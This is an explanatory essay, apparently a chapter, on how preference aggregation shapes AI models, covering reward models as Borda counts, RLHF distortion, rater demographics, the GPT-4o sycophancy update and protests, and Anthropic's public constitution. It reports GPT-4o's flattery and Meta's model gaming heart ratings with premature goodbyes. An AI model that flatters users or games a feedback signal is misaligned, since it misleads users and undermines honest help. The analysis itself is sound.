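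The size of the problem depends mainly on the angle between groups, which Feffer and colleagues did not estimate from the Moral Machine data. Men and women leaned the same way on all nine factors, as did conservatives and progressives, so the angles between those groups are probably small. At 30 degrees, a minority of 30% still wins 29.6% of disputes, so the shortfall hardly matters. Countries differed more. For example, the preference for saving the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than in Latin America. The angles may be wider still on questions such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and averaging would then serve a minority badly.

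### What became of the idea

Noothigattu and colleagues presented their system as a proof of concept, and some of them soon tried the approach on a more everyday problem. With 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, they helped build a system for deciding which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The project used a Borda count, rather than averaging, to combine the models. Unlike most visitors to the Moral Machine, these voters knew the subject and had a stake in the outcome. However, somebody still had to decide who counted as a stakeholder.

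Another team, led by Rachel Freedman, asked 289 paid online workers to compare eight types of kidney patient and used the answers to break ties between equally good sets of transplants. Noothigattu and colleagues objected to how that team turned choices into weights. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the method gives the young patient nine times the weight. But the 90% measures only how often people choose the young patient, not how much more they value that patient's life.

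Feffer and colleagues describe how other researchers put the driving dilemmas to Swiss customers, added privacy protection to the voting method and compared ways of combining crowdsourced judgments. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the mathematics to other definitions of a better outcome, including that a majority prefers it. It found many voting rules that choose well by these definitions, but left the problem of strategic answers to future work.

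This system was easy to analyse because it fitted a vector to each person and then combined the vectors openly. Chatbot developers also use pairwise comparisons, but they usually train one reward model on everybody's answers at once.

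## Reward models trained on pooled human comparisons

Chatbot developers have no equivalent of the Moral Machine's 23 numbers for everything a chatbot might write, so they train a reward model to score the text. Like a vote, this combines many people's preferences into one result, and under simple conditions it ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would.

### How comparisons train a chatbot

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, also called annotators, compare pairs of responses. The developer fits a reward model to their choices, then uses that model's scores to train the chatbot, usually limiting how far the training can move it from its starting point.

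To fit the reward model, developers generally rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which links scores to choices. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of two responses, then:

probability that a rater picks *a* over *b* = exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*)))

The probability that a rater prefers *a* depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if *a* scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but it makes the same assumption about how people choose.

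If 73 of 100 raters pick response *a* over response *b*, all 100 may lean slightly towards *a* and sometimes waver, or 73 may firmly want *a* while 27 firmly want *b*. The fitted reward gap between the responses is one point in both cases, because the reward model's input includes the responses but not who compared them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context.

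Raters' instructions can be hidden context too. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters were asked to pick the more helpful and honest response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these requests, and the model trained on helpfulness did so for 52.4%. The pooled model did so for 25.1%, a compromise between safety and helpfulness that nobody had chosen.

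### Why pooling works like a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted in this way ranks responses by Borda count. Borda points are usually awarded by rank, which is equivalent to counting how many times a response beats another when every voter compares every pair. The best-fitting scores make each response's predicted average win rate match its actual one, apart from a small correction. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by how often they win on average.

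This can go against the majority. In the abortion essay example, let A be the essay as the user asked for it, B the essay with the opposing case added, and C a clumsier version of B. Of 100 raters, 60 rank them A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets two points from each of the 60, or 120. B gets one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, or 140. C gets 40. B wins, although raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40.

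Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same raters, with each pair compared equally often, puts B about 0.3 points above A and A about 1.2 points above C. These scores predict the following choices:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Share predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can match all three results, and the best fit reverses the result for A and B. Training on these scores would push the chatbot to add the opposing case, which most raters did not want.

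Without C, A wins by 60 to 40. Every rater prefers B to C, so C could never have won, but including it changed the winner. B gets most of its lead by beating C, a worse copy of itself, and that comparison has nothing to do with whether the essay should include the opposing case. For that reason, calling B a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last is a weak defence of Borda here.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) examines this problem for near-duplicates, such as a response with one adjective replaced by a synonym, and proposes ways to train reward models so that adding a near-duplicate barely changes their scores. Near-duplicates can get into the data by accident if a language model repeats itself, or someone can add them to influence the result.

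The developer can also change the winner by choosing how often raters see each pair. If it shows A against B more than twice as often as each of the other two pairs, A gets the higher score, even with the same raters and C included. *Aggregation*, a chapter in an online Stanford textbook, warns that developers may show raters long or controversial responses more often, which changes the voting rule without anyone deciding to.

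The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, scores that can take any value for any response, and a small penalty on large scores. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly, because they are neural networks trained on limited data and have to score many responses that nobody compared. The Borda count therefore only approximates what they do, but departing from the proof's conditions doesn't turn the method into majority rule.

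Raters who understood the method could gain by lying. If the 60 claimed to prefer C to B, A would still get 120 points, while B would fall to 80 and C would rise to 100. Hired raters probably have little reason to do this, since they may never use the chatbot. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that when people do have a stake, deciding between each pair of responses by a separate vote removes the incentive to lie. The proof assumes that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features, and the developer would have to estimate how everyone would vote on each pair.

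### Responses that raters never see

Raters can only choose among the responses that the developer shows them, and language models usually write those responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this leaves out views that many people hold. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, each person picked a favourite from four possible responses. The researchers had chosen three of the four to differ in values, for example by comforting someone after a loss in a secular or a religious way.

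People disagreed widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a leaning that matched only 41% of people's preferences. The 41% figure is approximate because another model classified the responses, and its labels matched the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time.

Asking a model for several responses did not help much. Averaged across the models, only 15% of sets of four included at least one response with traditional values. Zhang and colleagues then asked each model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values", which raised the figure to 60%. Common training methods also learned traditional preferences better from these more varied sets. The same methods had struggled even with PRISM, a public dataset with demographically balanced raters, so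 a representative sample of raters cannot make up for a narrow choice of responses.

### How some raters count for more

Training a reward model normally gives each comparison equal weight, so raters who make more comparisons have more influence than they would under one person, one vote. If one rater makes 50 comparisons and ten others make two each, the first supplies 50 of the 70, or 71%. If that rater always prefers writing an essay as asked and the others always prefer adding the opposing case, writing it as asked wins by 50 comparisons to 20, although ten of the eleven raters oppose it.

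A developer can correct for unequal contributions by giving each rater's comparisons a total weight of one, but only if it knows who made each comparison. Outsiders can seldom check how unequal the contributions are. According to *BA-DPO* (2026), few public datasets identify their raters even by a code number. One that does, MultiPref, contains 30,847 judgments from 227 people, an average of about 136 each.

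The imbalance matters most when an active rater's comparisons concern the disputed subject. Someone who compares 50 recipes gains little direct influence over how the reward model scores essays about abortion, but may gain some indirect influence because the model applies what it learns about tone or length to other subjects.

Weighting raters equally would still ignore how strongly each one prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most raters say they do not want to see information about Pell Grants, US government aid for students from low-income families. If the information takes one point of benefit from each of 80 richer students and gives 50 points to each of 20 poorer students, showing it yields a net gain of 920 points. The students still reject it by 80 to 20, and training teaches the chatbot to mention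 the grants less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no training method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The developer would need other evidence to learn how much the poorer students care. They add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since a group with extreme views may want something harmful.

Putting different people's benefits on one scale is also hard. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling all the values in a model of one person's preferences doesn't change that person's best choices but can change which option has the highest total across everyone. They therefore favour methods that use only how each person ranks the options. The 920 points in the Pell Grant example depend on a scale that a developer would have to defend.

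### How much average benefit pooling can lose

Comparisons can reveal a little about intensity if people sometimes choose inconsistently, because someone who barely prefers one response will pick the other fairly often. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this idea to calculate how badly different training methods can serve people on average. They define a method's distortion as:

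highest average utility possible ÷ average utility after training

Distortion is the ratio of the utility users could have had to the utility they get, taken at its largest value for any population. Utility is how much a response benefits a user, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the benefit they could have had.

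Each user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with scores equal to β times their utilities. A larger β means that users more reliably choose what benefits them. If a user would pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

Even unlimited comparisons may then fail to identify the best response. Suppose 19 of 100 such users get a utility of 1 from one response and nothing from any other, while the remaining 81 get nothing from that response and 0.1 from each of the others. Against any other response, it receives about 19 votes from the first group and 31 from the second, so it wins about half its comparisons, as every other response does. Yet its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If each user makes one comparison, the developer cannot tell which response is more than twice as good on average.

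Gölz and colleagues show that, because of cases like this, no method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

For a β of 4.6, this distortion is about 2.34. Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. The method looks for a mix of responses that raters would not, on balance, reject in favour of any other permitted mix. It does not fit scores. In this analysis, RLHF and DPO have the same, higher distortion.

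| Method, with β about 4.6 | Chatbot free to change completely | Chatbot kept close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | Above 2.34, at most about 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of pairing responses |

Developers normally keep a chatbot close to its starting point, so the result for that case is the more relevant one. In Gölz and colleagues' example, raters mostly compare two responses with a third that the chatbot is hardly allowed to give. The scores then reflect how each of the two does against the third, so the two end up in the wrong order, much as C distorted the contest between A and B.

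These are worst cases, so they do not show that current chatbots lose anything like this much. The analysis treats one request at a time, assumes the same β for everyone, and allows unlimited comparisons. The example of exponential loss depends on raters comparing responses very different from those the chatbot tends to produce. Developers often have raters compare the model's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case. Their results are a good reason to examine how developers choose which responses raters compare, but they are weaker evidence that RLHF fails in practice.

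They raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' comparisons. It also fits one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. The ranking may therefore depend partly on which models users happened to compare.

Switching to Nash learning would also change the outcome. With the 60 and 40 raters above, it would choose A, because A beats both B and C. That restores the majority's choice but gives nothing to the 40 who wanted the opposing case. A good average is weak evidence of how well any particular group fares.

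*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group that a developer names in advance, including overlapping ones. Its method gives different groups different responses. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving people different coffees harms nobody else, but the method would be harder to defend for political persuasion, where people also care what the chatbot tells others.

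### Who the raters are

Conitzer and colleagues report that developers and researchers have found raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and through firms such as Upwork and Scale AI. These raters also select themselves, by signing up for the work at the pay offered. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found that Google's Gemini reports mention considering gender, age and ethnic diversity for certain data, but don't make clear whether that included preference comparisons. The reports also don't state how many comparisons Google collected.

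*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters' backgrounds affect their ratings by asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to gender-related requests. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, Black participants gave ratings 44% higher than White participants did, and conservatives gave ratings over 25% higher than liberals did. The type of regression suggests that these percentages describe the odds of giving a higher rating, so the gaps on the five-point scale are probably smaller than they sound.

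Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, scored the trained models' responses for lower toxicity or greater emotional awareness, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Scores were 5.0 percentage points higher when the feedback came from liberals rather than conservatives, 4.7 points higher for White rather than Black participants, and 3.4 points higher for women rather than men. The choice of raters can therefore change a model's behaviour, but these results do not show that one group's ratings were better, because that depends on the standard GPT-4o mini applied.

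How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than which group of raters they chose. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating for each response. A developer that takes a majority vote before training therefore discards useful information, even if it recruited a varied group of raters.

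Members of the same group were also far from unanimous about toxicity. Agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. A sample with the right number of conservatives or women can still miss much of the variation among them.

Other evidence points to smaller differences. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 raters to choose the preferable action in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders were about equally likely to pick actions that showed a given trait. These are averages over many scenarios, so groups with the same average could still disagree about particular cases. But the finding suggests that the make-up of the rater pool matters much less for some questions than for others.

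Working conditions could also affect raters' choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading disturbing material, may favour responses they would not choose on reflection. It shows mathematically how such a shift could enter the reward model, but nobody knows how large the effect is in practice. If the effect is large, better pay and psychological support would improve the data as well as the raters' lives.

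### How far laboratories still rely on human comparisons

In 2024 Conitzer and colleagues described RLHF as the main method that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used to align their models. In August 2026 Wojtowicz and colleagues still called it the standard approach for the most advanced models. Neither group says how much of a chatbot's training depends on human comparisons, and that share may be falling. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, AI models are taking over more of the judging, as when a developer has a model choose between responses using the principles in a constitution.

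If a developer replaces human raters with a judge model trained on earlier human comparisons, the judge may pass on those raters' preferences, including any bias from strain or from who signed up. This could also lengthen the lag in human input, because a new chatbot might follow opinions that people gave several models ago. It would be harder, too, to trace a preference back to the people who first expressed it.

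Developers can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give while chatting. This feedback comes from people who use the system, but only from those who choose to rate responses.

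## User ratings and the protest over GPT-4o

Few users rate a chatbot's responses. In one chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. With so few ratings in the developer tool, a tenth of the developers could have supplied two-thirds of them by rating 4% of their own exchanges.

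*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 people about ChatGPT's rating buttons in May 2023. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. The researchers recruited partly on forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts, so these figures may reflect the recruitment as much as who gives ratings. They also argue that the buttons encourage quick verdicts on single responses and discourage discussion among users. Unless a user adds a comment, a thumbs-down on an essay about abortion doesn't show whether they disliked its politics or its writing.

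### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused it to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this pattern sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful but can favour agreeable responses. It believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

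A small change in weighting can make a flattering response outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest response wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare the results. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but the company had no specific test for it before release. It released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

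Self-selection is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's A/B tests also track how people use the model, including people who never rate anything. Even a representative sample of users might have approved the update because, as Kazeev and Phan argue, people tend to reward agreement. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In Baum's terms, the problem was measurement (how views are identified) as well as standing (whose views count).

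Meta's experiment isolates the effect of ratings better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model, varying only the weight given to a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
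| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the most heavily optimised version produced goodbyes too early. Its 28% gain in hearts is about 280 extra per million messages, but everyone who used this version got the less helpful model. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores also fell, and the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so it also has the weaknesses of pooled comparisons.

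OpenAI has not published a comparable test of the April update with the ratings signal removed. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but outsiders can't tell how much.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong with it, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also said that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and that it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback". It later ran a public survey on its Model Spec.

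### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. After many users complained, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the paid Plus plan, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

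Altman admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though he thought GPT-5 performed better in most ways, according to Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (2025). OpenAI therefore learned something from the protest that its performance measures had missed. But the protest did not show how many of ChatGPT's users, about 700 million a week at the time, agreed with the protesters.

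In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. Only 381 accounts wrote these posts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user said that losing GPT-4o without notice was a huge blow to their creative business.

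Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had removed the model. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that proper notice might have satisfied some of the protesters.

The campaign continued for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one account for every 110,000 weekly users, though people also protested elsewhere. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o and 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. These percentages are provisional because GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classified the posts, and Wu has not finished checking its reliability.

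The number of posts is poor evidence of what the public wants, as is the number of comments in a mass campaign on a federal rule. But people who post about losing a model may have far more at stake than those who never noticed the change.

### Should strong preferences count for more?

The case for listening to a small group with strong preferences is unusually good here, because nobody else had to use GPT-4o. Other users could ignore an extra menu option, although they bore some of the cost of the computing power and staff time for an old model. Suppose each user's share of that cost was one cent a month. If one user in 1,000 wanted GPT-4o, keeping it would be worthwhile as long as that person valued it at more than the $9.99 a month it cost the others. Someone who had built a business around the model could easily value it that highly, but a majority vote might still remove it.

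The argument is weaker when a group's strong feelings change what everybody gets. The ratings behind the April update did this, and the August protest may have too. OpenAI (2026) says the feedback "directly shaped" its later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. The company also added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which let people who want a friendlier chatbot have one without imposing it on others.

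Posts are also a rough measure of how much people care. Lai warns that users write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage. Choosing the old model day after day is better evidence, because it means giving up the newer one.

Other people may have had equally strong interests in GPT-4o's removal. In a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A user harmed in this way might not realise it, and would be unlikely to campaign against the model. Giving extra weight to the strong feelings people express would leave these users out.

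The product may also have created some of the attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. A developer that trains on ratings that reward warmth could produce a model people become attached to, and their attachment would then count as a reason to keep it. Meta's hearts, which cluster in emotional conversations, make this plausible. Nobody has shown that it happened with GPT-4o, and OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update. Losing the model could still hurt people whose attachment the product had encouraged. That is a good reason to give them time and help to adjust, but a weaker reason to keep the model indefinitely.

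### Why OpenAI gave way once but not twice

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to restore GPT-4o. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest. The model returned only for paying customers, and OpenAI credits "a subset of Plus and Pro users" with persuading it. Free users who felt just as strongly did not get the model back, so in practice whether a user's preference counted depended on payment.

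On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not say what total the 0.1% was based on. If it meant weekly users, and still had 700 million of them, 0.1% would be 700,000 people, more than 100 times the number of accounts in Wu's data.

The figure also understates how popular the model was among those who could choose it. Only paying subscribers could use the menu for selecting models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers, which is still a small minority. Some subscribers may also have given up on GPT-4o because, as Wu notes, from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to a different model during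 sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever one the user had selected.

Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune three days before the retirement. In Wu's data, posting peaked around that date, at a higher level than in August. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. It kept GPT-4o available to software developers through its programming interface, but four days later it withdrew the version that matched the one in ChatGPT, leaving an older one from November 2024.

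The volume of protest alone therefore cannot explain both decisions. By February OpenAI had given two weeks' notice, released models with adjustable warmth and seen how few people still used GPT-4o. It may also have had fewer subscriptions to lose. Any of these could explain the different outcome, as could the cost of running the model. OpenAI has not published how many subscribers cancelled in August or how it weighed the complaints, so outsiders cannot tell whether it responded to its users' distress, the threat to its revenue or the bad publicity.

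### How fast each channel worked

OpenAI reversed the April update about four days after finishing its release. In August it took one day to promise that GPT-4o would return and five days to restore it. The panel of randomly selected citizens that advised the European Commission on democracy took three months just to produce recommendations. The fastest channel was also the least representative, since it favoured people who post online, and OpenAI restored the model only for paying users.

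OpenAI could act this quickly partly because, in both cases, it only had to restore a model it already had. Changes that needed new training took longer. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI says the August feedback helped to shape, came out four months later, in December. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year to May 2025, about one every ten weeks, so even thumbs ratings could take weeks or months to affect a public model.

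A three-month consultation that began on 7 August would have ended in early November, far too late to influence GPT-4o's return but nearly three months before OpenAI announced the model's retirement. There was therefore time to ask a representative sample of users about retiring it.

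## Public input commissioned by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked recruited samples of the public about AI, instead of relying on people who choose to rate responses or post hashtags. In 2023 Anthropic used public votes to write a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed people in 19 countries and changed parts of its Model Spec. Later that year Anthropic commissioned a much larger survey of Americans, but its questions were about AI in general rather than how Claude should behave.

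### Writing a constitution from public votes

Anthropic ran the 2023 project with the Collective Intelligence Project. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The company's tools did not allow the researchers to match on race.

The sample was less representative than these quotas suggest. Pilot studies had produced a lot of spam, so the researchers invited only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. They expected this to introduce little bias, because 58% of Americans knew of ChatGPT in March 2023. But knowing of ChatGPT requires much less interest than reading and talking about it, so the filter probably favoured people especially interested in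 AI.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and add their own. Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

Polis gave participants more control over the agenda than the Moral Machine gave its visitors, who could only choose between two outcomes. The researchers still influenced the agenda. They wrote 21 "seed" statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by the constitution that Anthropic already used for Claude. They also removed participants' statements that were duplicated, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275 statements in all. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because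 changing a constitution would not enable the model to do that.

Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, since only the first few voters were more likely to see them. The final document gives some reason to doubt this, because its 75 principles keep the wording of at least nine seeds, sometimes merged with participants' own statements. But participants voted for those nine, and they would probably have proposed something similar anyway, since the seeds expressed widely shared views, such as that a chatbot should not endorse torture. The seeds may therefore have affected the wording more than the substance.

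### The rule for choosing statements

The researchers did not simply take the statements with the most votes. Software placed participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they had voted, with people who voted alike close together, and then divided them into two groups. Each statement received a score for group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

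The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, slightly above the median score of 0.70. The table shows how the rule would treat three invented statements if group A had 800 members and group B had 200.

| Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Agree overall | Score | Result |
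|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.48 | Dropped |
| 100% | 70% | 94% | 0.70 | Dropped |

The third statement has more support than the first, but the rule drops it because too few people in the smaller group agree. Either group, however small, blocks a statement if fewer than about 72% of its members agree. A "pass" counts against a statement as much as a "disagree" does. The rule therefore protects a minority from being overridden much better than an ordinary vote would. But it doesn't help a minority get what it wants, because the minority's favourite statements also need strong support from the other group.

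This protection covers only minorities that the software identifies as a group. If 5% of participants share an unusual view, the software may place them in a much larger group, where their dissent barely changes the score. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 86% of every group supports scores 0.74 with two groups but 0.64 with three, so a cut-off that it passes with two groups would exclude it with three.

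The scores are also less precise than a three-digit cut-off implies. The 275 statements received an average of at most 139 votes each. If the groups were equal in size, that would be about 70 votes per group, and a result of 85% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Chance therefore partly determined which statements near the cut-off were included.

### What the public constitution left out

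Huang and colleagues name two statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were seed statements that the researchers supplied. Other statements had little support overall, including proposals that AI should have emotions, that it should be an ordained minister, and that it should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

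The researchers had labelled eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial. Only one of these, against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a near equivalent in the final constitution. The other seven, on liberty, the common good, free speech, democracy, marginalised communities, historical injustices and non-Western perspectives, have no close counterpart.

The rule thus works best on questions where most people already agree, and it tends to exclude the disputed questions that make a vote seem necessary. When a user's freedom conflicts with other people's welfare, the model still has to respond, and its response will depend on the remaining principles and the rest of its training. Leaving out both statements about liberty therefore does not make the model neutral between them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

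Huang and colleagues also found little polarisation. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree, so it is 0 if everyone votes the same way and 1 if the votes split evenly. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 80% agreed, 5% disagreed and the rest passed. They suggest that public participation could therefore transcend partisan divides.

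That conclusion is too optimistic, because many of the statements were very general. Hardly anyone will vote against an AI being respectful, but people who agree on respect may disagree about what it requires, as Huang and colleagues note. Two principles in the public constitution, for example, suggest different responses to the request for a one-sided essay on abortion. One favours balanced information that reflects all sides, which suggests adding the opposing case. The other favours going along with the user's questions "without filter", which suggests writing the essay as asked. Participants approved both principles but never voted on which should prevail.

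### How the trained model behaved

Before training, two researchers split the statements into separate ideas, three merged duplicates, and each team settled its disagreements by consensus. The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Merging duplicates stopped an idea from gaining weight just because several people had submitted it independently. But repetition may also have shown that the idea mattered to people. Ten statements about objectivity and bias became four principles, and the researchers gave no principle extra weight for importance. Being creative and treating people with dignity each became one principle among 75.

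The researchers then trained two versions of the same model, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's existing constitution. They kept the data, settings and number of training steps the same, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
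| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Public input therefore barely reduced the model's ability. The Elo scores, which work like chess ratings, come from 500 comparisons by human raters for each pair of models. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. The paper labels the last score harmlessness in the text and harmfulness in the table, but it appears to mean that raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly less harmful.

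The clearest difference was in social bias, measured with a test called BBQ. It includes questions that give too little information for a definite answer, to check whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, race, religion and disability. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. This may be because the public constitution, unlike Anthropic's, had a principle about being accessible to disabled people, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of any one principle. Compared with Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic had already released, the public model was less biased in only six of the nine categories.

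The public model's answers to opinion-poll questions were also slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, scoring two to three percentage points below the other model's for each group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with its principles on impartiality. Participants may have wanted this, since someone can want a chatbot to keep quiet about politics without wanting it to agree with them politically.

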